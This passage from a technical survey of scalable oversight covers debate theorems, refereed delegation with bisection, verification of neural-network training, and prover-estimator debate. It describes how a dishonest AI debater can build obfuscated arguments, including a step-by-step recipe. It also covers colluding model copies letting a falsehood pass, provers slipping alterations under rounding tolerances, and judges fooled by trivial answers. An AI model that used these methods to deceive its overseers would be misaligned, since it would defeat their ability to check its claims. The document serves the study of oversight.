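Irving and colleagues extended this idea to every problem in PSPACE with their 2018 theorem DEBATE = PSPACE. Any such problem can be written as a claim of the form "there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a move x₂ such that …", ending in a condition that a fast judge can check. One debater chooses the x's and the other chooses the y's. The first debater has a winning strategy if the claim is true, and the second has one if it is false. The judge checks only the final condition for the moves the debaters made. With ten turns and ten options at each turn, the judge reads just one of ten billion possible debates.

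This argument relativises because the judge never needs a value like O(5, 3). The final condition may include questions to a person, but only about real cases. Competition can extend the method to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, if each debater can cross-examine its opponent by asking questions that the opponent must answer without remembering earlier ones.

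The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take far more computing power than any real model has. The doubly-efficient debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduces the computing power needed.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to other assumptions behind debate, namely that the two models have the right incentives and equal computational abilities, and that one of them is truthful.

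A developer can get close to equal ability by training two copies of the same model, but this doesn't make the two sides' tasks equally hard. A dishonest debater may be able to construct a long argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent cannot find. The copies also tend to have the same gaps in knowledge, so if neither has noticed the record that mentions a bribe, the false claim goes unchallenged.

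Chen and colleagues are particularly concerned by the assumption of truthfulness. Guan and colleagues add that scalable oversight matters most when developers do not know whether they can trust any model. This objection is slightly too strong, because debate needs only a model that argues for the truth when doing so wins the game, not one with an honest character. In a zero-sum game, one side always has that incentive. However, training has to make the models try to win. Two models that share a goal outside the game, such as getting their overseers to accept a particular falsehood, could agree to let it pass.

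AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the original debate game, cross-examination and two later protocols as all insufficient in at least some way.

### When one prover can manage with an oracle

Chen and colleagues therefore ask what a single prover can do when the computation relies on an oracle. They start from *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024), which showed that no single-prover protocol lets a judge check every computation that uses a random oracle while doing much less work than running the computation itself. This is true even if the judge only has to catch cheating provers whose computing power is limited.

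For example, suppose a computation takes the answers to a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. One false answer changes the output, so the judge has to check nearly all of them. The judge could run this computation but wants to avoid the work, whereas the result by Chang and colleagues concerns problems that the judge could never solve alone.

Chen and colleagues avoid the obstacle by restricting either the computation or the oracle.

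**Robust computations.** A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then rely on a spot check:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It cannot change the list afterwards without breaking the cryptography.
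3. It proves that it has a list which matches the fingerprint, and that the computation gives the claimed output when it uses the listed answers. The list takes the place of the oracle, so the rest is ordinary code and existing single-prover methods apply.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

Suppose ε is 1% and the claimed output is false. More than 1% of the listed answers must then be wrong. The judge samples 200 entries, and the chance that it misses every wrong one is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, which is just under 0.14. With 700 samples, it falls below one in a thousand. These numbers are the same for a list of ten thousand entries or a billion. (The theorem itself guarantees only that the total error is at most one half, but the judge can repeat the protocol to lower it.)

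This version is secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but in that one the judge's work grows with the size and depth of the computation.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on every single answer is not very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

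But robustness is hard to achieve when every passage must be correct, as in the contract example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues reuse. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and three people judge each one. A dishonest prover can hide one bad passage by falsifying only two of the 30,000 answers. The computation is therefore robust only for ε below 2/30,000, and the spot check would need more samples than there are answers. Asking more people about each passage does not help, because the prover can still concentrate its false answers on one passage. The method suits questions such as whether most passages are clear, as long as the true share of clear passages is not close to half.

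Redundancy also works best when people make independent mistakes. AISI points out that human biases are highly correlated across judges, so most of them may make the same error. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make the idea of redundancy precise.

**Low-degree oracles.** In their other setting, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query at any point of the field. The prover encodes all the computation's oracle queries in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F. The judge picks a random point u and checks that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u). One check is enough because, as in sum-check, two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. If the computation makes S queries and the oracle has degree d, an incorrect F can agree with the correct one at no more than S × d points. With a million queries, degree 100 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements,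 the chance of picking such a point is at most about 3 in 10³¹. A database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but someone the judge trusts has to compute the extension.

Later work by Guan and colleagues loosens some of these requirements by using a developer's ability to save and restore an AI model's state. The judge lets the prover compute its list, saves the state, asks for one entry, then restores the state and asks for another. The prover has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. This replaces the cryptographic fingerprint and makes the protocol secure against provers with unlimited computing power. The protocol still requires the computation to be robust, and it fails if the prover can store information for itself somewhere that the judge does not restore.

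*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) drops the robustness requirement by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. The prover can then show that every answer on its list is genuine without the judge asking the oracle again. One prover is enough for any computation with such an oracle, but the judge has to trust the holder of the signing key, which might be a laboratory, a physician or a secure chip.

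All of these protocols assume that the honest prover can query the oracle as often as the computation requires. If the oracle is a person, these queries use up the human time that the scheme is meant to save. With signatures, a person has to answer and sign every question. With a spot check, the prover could instead predict most of the person's answers, and the person would answer only the sampled questions. But even if just 0.1% of the predictions are wrong, a check of 200 samples will find an error in about 18% of runs, and the judge will reject a prover that was trying to be honest. The prover therefore has a strong reason to model the person accurately, though it has little opportunity to persuade them.

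### Whether a small neural network counts as readable code

Replacing the human judge with a small neural network seems to remove the problem. Anyone who has the network's weights can express its calculations, with some rounding, as arithmetic over a finite field. In principle, IP = PSPACE then applies, so a single prover could convince a weak judge of the verdict the network would reach after reading a million passages, without the judge running the network a million times. This doesn't work if the developer can reach the network only through a paid interface, because the network is then an oracle again.

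The evidence that this works in practice is incomplete. Chen and colleagues report no experiments. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a small digit classifier of the same design as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Their computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of an image and checked whether a majority of its predictions matched a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the judge's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, while the prover took about 59 times as long as direct evaluation.

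However, Guan and colleagues treated the classifier as an oracle and looked up its answers in a precomputed table. They also selected 50 images for which the computation was robust. The experiment therefore tests spot checks on a robust computation, and does not show that a prover can prove anything about the network's own code. The task did not need a prover, as they acknowledge, because the judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself.

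In a separate experiment, they ran a single-prover system on the BLAKE3 hash function, whose code is readable and uses no oracle. The prover handled about a million runs of the function's core step in 10.6 seconds on one processor core, while an existing system took 19.8 seconds. This shows that such tools can handle large ordinary programs, but a hash function consists of simple bit operations and is very different from a neural network.

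The most relevant work may come from cryptography. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing proofs that a neural network produced a particular output, for networks ranging from image classifiers to large language models. These proofs need only one prover. None of the three papers measures whether they are efficient enough to use for every training label in an oversight game.

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only what verdict the network gives. Some language-model judges approve an answer that consists of a single colon. If a developer used one of these judges, a prover could prove that the judge accepts this answer, but the answer would still be wrong.

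## Settling disputes over long computations by checking one step

A single prover can convince a judge that a neural network produced a given output, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that making the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. With a second prover, they get the total overhead below a factor of ten. An exact judge still benefits from an opponent here because it could check any step of the computation but doesn't have the resources to check them all.

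### Searching for the disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum introduced the method as *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer gives the same program to two or more servers. If they return the same answer, the client accepts it. If the answers differ, the client acts as the judge and the servers as the provers.

Two provers that start from the same state and finish in different ones must diverge at some step. The judge finds such a step by binary search, which van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014), in *VerSum*, also use to check computations over the Bitcoin ledger. Suppose Alice and Bob run a program for 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, and report different results:

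1. The judge asks both for a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the computer's whole state at the halfway point, after 2³⁹ steps. Sending it commits a prover to one state.
2. If the fingerprints match, the judge keeps the second half of the computation. If they differ, it keeps the first half.
3. The judge asks about the midpoint of the half it kept, and so on. After 40 rounds, only one step is left. Alice and Bob agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
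4. The judge executes that step and rejects the answer of whoever got it wrong.

With 32-byte hashes, the provers send about 2.5 kilobytes during the search. The judge doesn't need the full state to execute the last step. The provers hash the memory cells in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove the contents of one cell in a memory of a billion, a prover sends the cell and about 30 hashes, and the judge recomputes the hashes on the path from that cell to the top.

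A small example shows why a liar can't avoid being caught. In each of its eight steps, the program squares the current number, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. Bob gives a false result for step 6 and computes the remaining steps correctly from it.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 2 | 5 | 26 | 77 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 5 | 26 | 77 | 30 | 11 | 22 | 85 |

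The judge compares the debaters' values at step 4, where both report 77, then at step 6, where Bob reports 11 and his opponent reports 1, and then at step 5, where both report 30. It computes 30² + 1 = 901, keeps the last two digits, 01, and rejects Bob's answer. Bob could have reported the true value, 1, at step 6, but he would then have needed an incorrect step to get from 1 to 85 in the last two steps.

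Alice only has to run the program and keep records. Bob gains nothing from eloquence or from predicting the judge, whose procedure is public. With many provers, the judge can reach the correct result as long as one is honest, even if all the others conspire against it, and the judge doesn't need to know which one is honest.

Bisection still works when a step is a question to an oracle because, unlike sum-check, it doesn't turn the program into polynomials. The oracle must always give the same answer to the same question.

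### When both provers lie

If Alice and Bob report the same false answer, there is no dispute, so the judge accepts the answer without checking any steps. If they report different false answers, the search exposes whoever got the disputed step wrong, but the other may have lied elsewhere in the computation. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that when all k provers are dishonest, their protocol exposes k − 1 of them and accepts a false answer from the remaining one.

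This guarantee is weaker than sum-check's, which protects the judge even when the only prover is dishonest. Van den Hooff and colleagues defend the assumption that at least one server is honest. A client chooses operators it believes to be honest and worries that someone may hack or coerce one of them. If the operators are independent, an attacker is unlikely to compromise them all.

Two copies of the same AI model are not independent in this way, and they may give the same false answer without communicating. A developer could use models from different companies, or recheck some answers at random even when neither model disputes them.

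Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, calculate the fine that would deter a prover from cheating to save money. If the system catches 5% of cheats and never penalises an honest prover, the fine must be more than 20 times what cheating saves. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that lies for some other purpose and doesn't care about the fine.

### Blockchains and delegated training

People already use these disputes, mainly on blockchains. Every full node on a blockchain such as Ethereum repeats every computation, which makes computation there expensive. An optimistic rollup runs transactions elsewhere and posts only the results. A result stands unless someone submits a proof that it is wrong, called a fraud proof, within a fixed period. Arun and colleagues trace three such systems, TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism, back to refereed delegation.

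The judge in such a system is a program on the blockchain. Ethereum Blog's *smart contracts courts not smart judges* (2016) gives the example of a program that has to determine whether White can force a win from a chess position. The program queries two outside players, at least one of whom is honest. If they disagree, the one who said yes has to supply a winning move. This doesn't require the program to play chess well, as long as the honest player plays perfectly.

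Yao and colleagues used an Ethereum test network to coordinate disputes about neural networks. Posting a result cost about 226,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and a full dispute cost about 2 million.

Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised machine learning. Suppose a client pays two providers to train the same model on the same data, and they return different weights. The judge first looks for the training step at which they diverged. Hashing the full state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after every step, so each provider saves a limited number of checkpoints. After the judge finds the first checkpoint that differs, the providers rerun the stretch just before it and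 save more checkpoints within that stretch. With 20 checkpoints per round, they repeat less than 6% of the training and need a few hundred gigabytes to store the weights. With 100, they repeat about 1% and need a few terabytes.

Next, the judge finds the first operator in that training step, such as a matrix multiplication, where the two records differ. If the providers disagree about which operator belongs there, the judge consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it checks the hashes they have already agreed on. The judge has to compute something only if they disagree about the output, and then it runs just that one operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

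### Honest provers that disagree

Bisection assumes that two honest provers get the same result down to the last bit. This is usually false for neural networks because they use floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips group long sums differently, so a judge that requires exact equality could rule against an honest prover.

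Even the same chip can give different results for the same computation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab found batch size to be the main cause in language models. Batch size is the number of requests the server processes together, and it affects how the server groups the terms of a sum.

One solution is to fix the order of operations. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds up the terms within each entry in the same order. On an A100, a data-centre chip, this added 67% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter language model and 58% to the time to run it. On the smaller T4, training took nearly five times as long. This version of RepOps worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers.

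Gensyn has since extended the approach to a whole cluster. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any training step on a single CPU, NVIDIA GPU or Apple GPU and get the same bits. They also had to make all these chips treat very small numbers alike, draw the same random numbers and read the data in the same order.

No volunteer can replay the full run on one machine, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps. They have no rival prover, as Verde does, that has run the whole computation and can point to a bad step. If they replay a random 90% of the steps, they have a one in ten chance of missing a single altered step. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the audit needs to cover every step.

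Integers are another option because computers can add them in any order without rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical language-model outputs on ARM and x86-64 processors, the two most common families. On a test image, an integer version of an image-segmentation model selected the same 65,536-pixel mask as the floating-point version.

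TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, instead lets the results differ slightly. A challenger disputes an answer only if it differs from the challenger's own by more than rounding normally causes. TAO adds only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Across four models, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds to narrow to a single operator, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

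However, a cheating prover can try to exploit a tolerance by making changes small enough to stay within it. Yao and colleagues tested this by trying to change the models' outputs with small alterations that stayed within the limits. With worst-case limits derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. With limits based on measured differences between four types of GPU, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models, no attack succeeded and the system accused no honest prover. But a committee has to apply the tighter limits, so the user must trust that most of its members are honest. The result also covers only the attacks they tested.

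### Doubly-efficient debate

In Verde, every disputed step is a fixed operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to computations in which some steps require human judgment. They also drop the 2018 theorem's assumption of perfect play. In their version, an honest debater should win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

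The definition of doubly efficient debate uses three quantities: the honest debaters' running time P, the judge's running time V, and the number of questions q that the judge asks the oracle. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Whichever debater is right must be able to win with probability above one half against any opponent. A debate is doubly efficient if P grows polynomially and the judge does far less work than the debaters, ideally asking only a fixed number of questions.

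Suppose the computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory, and each question to the oracle has length l. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these bounds, where O(…) leaves out constant factors:

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
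| Random answers, with cross-examination | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The protocol for fixed answers also uses bisection. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this within that half until one step remains, which the judge executes. The judge reads each stated memory in full, so the protocol needs no hashes, but the judge's time grows with the memory size S. For a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, the judge reads about 40 states.

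Cross-examination lets the judge question separate copies of the debaters and read only part of what they write. Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob points to a step, and the judge reads that step and its inputs. In both protocols the honest debater always wins.

Human answers vary, which makes the last case harder. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and one step asks whether a study has a clear flaw:

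1. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the debate continues as if the answer were yes. Neither debater alone can bias the outcome.
3. Bob can stop the debate and challenge the estimate. The judge then asks many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.
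4. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final result.

K measures how much small errors in these estimates can affect the result. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than Kδ. K is small for an average and large for a question such as whether the number of yes answers is odd. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

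The number of questions doesn't grow with T, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge must detect errors of about 1 in 600, which takes roughly 20 million answers for a single challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the theorem in Lean that has different constants, so this figure isn't an estimate of what a practical system would need. But needing so many answers makes the theorem hard to apply directly to human judges.

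All these theorems also assume that Alice can break the argument into steps that a person could check, and that an honest Bob can find the wrong step by doing the computation himself. Bob may fail if Alice splits a claim into subclaims that he can't evaluate.

### Replacing the person with a program

If a deterministic program answers the judge's questions instead of a person, the protocols for fixed answers apply. One run of the program settles the challenge that would have taken 20 million human answers. A language model that samples its words at random can also answer the questions if the developer fixes the random numbers, but the judge and debaters then have to deal with rounding differences.

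Using a program instead of a person as the oracle also changes the debaters' task. The theorems let both debaters query the oracle as they prepare their arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debaters to predict a human oracle's answers from what they learned in training, so even an honest debater needs an accurate model of the person. If the oracle is a program, the debaters can run it, which removes this reason to model people unless the program itself imitates human judgment.

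Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose asking people to judge only during training. Once the system is in use, users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, and no person settles the objection. A program could keep judging after training and settle each objection.

With a human judge, debate saves human time, and the developer may accept a lot of computation in return. With a program as judge, debate saves only the judge's computing time, and total computation goes up because each debater does at least as much work as the original computation. Debate then makes sense if the judge has far less computing power than the debaters, as on a blockchain, or if the developer trusts only a small part of its hardware. Otherwise, the judge should run the computation itself.

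A program may also be consistently wrong. If Alice can choose the solution as well as argue for it, she can search for one that the program wrongly approves. Bob can't win by pointing out the mistake, because the program will repeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

### Amplification with a program as the overseer

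Amplification also breaks a long computation into parts, but no opponent checks them. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hard-coded rule on tasks that included repeated permutations, finding the distance between two points in a network, and following a chain of variable assignments.

In the permutation task, suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 64 shuffles. A program can ask the learning model X where item 5 is after 32 shuffles, and then where the item in that position goes after another 32. If X can already answer questions about 32 shuffles, the two answers give it a training example for 64. Starting from the single shuffle given in the question, X needs six doublings to reach 64.

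Amplification makes the same split as bisection, but bisection follows only one half at each stage and ends with a step that the judge executes. Amplification needs both halves to be right, and nobody checks the combined answer, so errors can build up. If X adds a new error of 0.1% at each doubling, the error rate grows to 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5%, 3.1% and about 6.3%. Continuing to train X on the easier questions can reduce this growth, because it improves the examples for the harder ones. In the experiments, errors did not build up enough to prevent learning.

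The experiments showed that a network can learn to answer questions for which nobody supplied an answer, using only a rule that splits questions and combines results. But Christiano and colleagues wrote the splitting rule for each of the five tasks from an algorithm they already knew, so the results don't show that the method works when nobody knows how to split the question.

In later work on debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to avoid writing the rule in advance. They prove that nearly the same bounds hold if Alice first proposes a solution, which can include her own plan for splitting the problem and a justification of each part. For example, if the question is whether caffeine improves learning, she could propose a way to review the literature, defend it and carry it out. Bob can challenge any step of the plan, the justification or the review, and the judge checks only that step.

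To replace the person here, a program has to check whether a step of the plan is justified. If Alice splits a theorem into formal lemmas, a proof checker can do this by checking that the lemmas together imply the theorem. It can't check whether six weeks of caffeine is long enough to affect exam results, so that step needs a person or a learned verifier.

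## Arguments whose flaw no debater can find

Bisection works because the honest prover has run the whole computation and can compare its record with the liar's. Often no debater has such a record. A strong model may reach an answer quickly using what it learned in training, even when a justification that a weak judge could check step by step would be too long to write out. Researchers hoped that two strong debaters could show whether to trust this huge argument by exploring a single path through it. This fails if a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can locate.

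### Human debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They kept only judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

At first, dishonest debaters evaded questions, or made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano countered these tricks with stricter rules. For example, a teammate who had seen only the early part of a debate had to explain what an early statement meant, so the debater could not reinterpret it later. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

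An argument of this kind supports a false answer with a long chain of claims, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the answer is false, but the honest one can say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. Whichever claim the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a true answer may need one. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was laid out, and an error in any one of many of those claims could have undermined the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can object that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent makes the same objection to an obfuscated argument.

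They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F:

1. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. She claims A and also "if A, then F". Together these imply F. One of the two is false, but nobody knows which.
2. She picks another such statement, B, and supports A with two claims: "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A".
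3. She picks C and supports "if A, then F" in the same way.

Exactly one of the four claims from steps 2 and 3 is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Their evidence is qualitative, with no figures for how often judges reached the wrong verdict, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

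### Why an exact judge does not help

The standard example is testing whether a number is prime. A computer can often show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

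*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026 revision) explains how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Alice claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two huge secret primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test, which shows that x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But he would have to find a factor of x to know which one, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being hard. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it into smaller ones and again claims that none contains a factor.

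The judge in this debate can be a perfect machine. The last claim on the path is that a particular number does not divide x, which the judge checks with a single division. Eloquence cannot affect the result, but Alice still wins nearly every time because the path almost always ends at a number that really does not divide x. A proof checker would also accept that claim.

A machine judge does remove a different difficulty that Barnes and Christiano met, which is that the judge must be very precise. In their honest arguments, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a claim at the end of a path was about 100% versus 96%, and a human judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. A program can be this precise about claims it can decide, but that helps only if the debate reaches a flawed claim.

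Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime-number example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. Their physics arguments had no comparably obvious sign that failing to find a flaw would prove little.

Bob could also try to expose the bluff. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests that he multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor. He knows the answer, so he can catch the copy if it pretends to know. But this requires Bob to produce realistic problems whose solutions he already knows, which he can't do for some problems, such as finding an input that gives a prescribed output under a cryptographic hash function. The copy might also admit that it doesn't know, and nobody has worked out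 how much that should count against Alice's original claim.

### What a complete proof costs

A complete formal proof avoids the problem. The proof checker's kernel rejects a flawed proof at the first bad step, so nobody has to guess where the flaw is, and Alice can't leave out the divisions she hasn't done.

The doubly-efficient debate protocol offers similar protection for arguments that rely on human judgment, but it also requires Alice to write out every step. Suppose her short argument has a million steps, and each would take another million to explain to the judge. The full argument would have a trillion steps, whereas a recursive debate, in which Bob picks one step and Alice expands only that one, would need about two million. If the argument is obfuscated, Bob can't reliably pick the flawed step, so the debaters can't rely on the shorter debate.

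If debaters must give the whole argument, they cannot establish many true claims. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something, perhaps from experience with similar problems, without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The 2018 theorem covered all of PSPACE, but Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the complexity class MA. These are claims with a proof short enough to write down and for a fast judge, who may use random numbers, to check.

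### Prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate tries to keep the saving by giving Bob an easier job. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Bob therefore only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true:

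1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw selects one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice's reward is proportional to the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability if she said "too low", and to the reverse if she said "too high". Bob's reward is the negative of hers.
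5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims that all have to be true. One is false, and nobody knows which. Bob answers that exactly one is false and each has a 99% chance of being true, which fits his view that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

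Now suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob dishonestly gives the same numbers as before. His probability for the whole claim is as wrong as it could be, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging one, so a single round barely distinguishes an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

The stability condition limits how much an argument can depend on such small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, at each split and for every ε, random answers that get each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε get the combined verdict wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument with 100 essential subclaims is ρ-stable only if ρ is at least 100. The stakes in the debate grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice's eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

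With d levels of splitting, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two bounds on Alice's payoff:

- **Honest Alice:** if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- **Any Alice:** for each strategy she might use, some Bob with comparable resources keeps her average payoff to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power.

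Stability is needed only to ensure that Alice can win when her claim is true. If her argument is unstable, Bob can still stop her from profiting by a lie, but she may also lose with a true claim.

The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over questions, so the judge may be wrong on any particular one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so a developer has to keep retraining Bob as Alice changes. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers to all the subclaims. Nobody can run that procedure, so training would have to find Bob in some other way.

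The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem's definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that enough independent evidence for a claim always yields a stable argument, but the corrected paper doesn't include that result.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it doesn't solve her original examples. Her problem was how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and their protocol excludes arguments in which errors can build up, such as proofs where every step must be right. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change anyone's view much of how serious the problem is. He also said that Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows, because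 a much stronger Alice could hide a flaw that she can see.

### Random checks on stable arguments

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In this version, described by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob estimates no probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q subclaims and states whether each is true. An agreed rule must turn these answers into her overall answer, or she loses.
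2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it in turn.
4. After d levels, the judge checks the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer is right.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the overall result. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ:

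ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

This is a linear program, and its solution also gives the probability tᵢ/ρ with which Bob picks subclaim i.

The rule works because, if Alice's overall answer is wrong, correcting all her wrong subanswers would change the result, so those subanswers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that subanswer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. If the total weight is at most ρ at each of d levels, the judge catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d).

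Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice asserts that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it is wrong is at least 17 in 66, slightly more than a quarter. Li and colleagues round this to ρ = 4.

If Alice asserts only 50 supporting papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ rises to 50. If the rule is AND, so that all 99 subclaims have to be true, ρ equals the full width of 99. At a depth of five levels, the differences are enormous:

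| Rule and Alice's answers | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | about 4 | 1,024 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 50 | 312.5 million |
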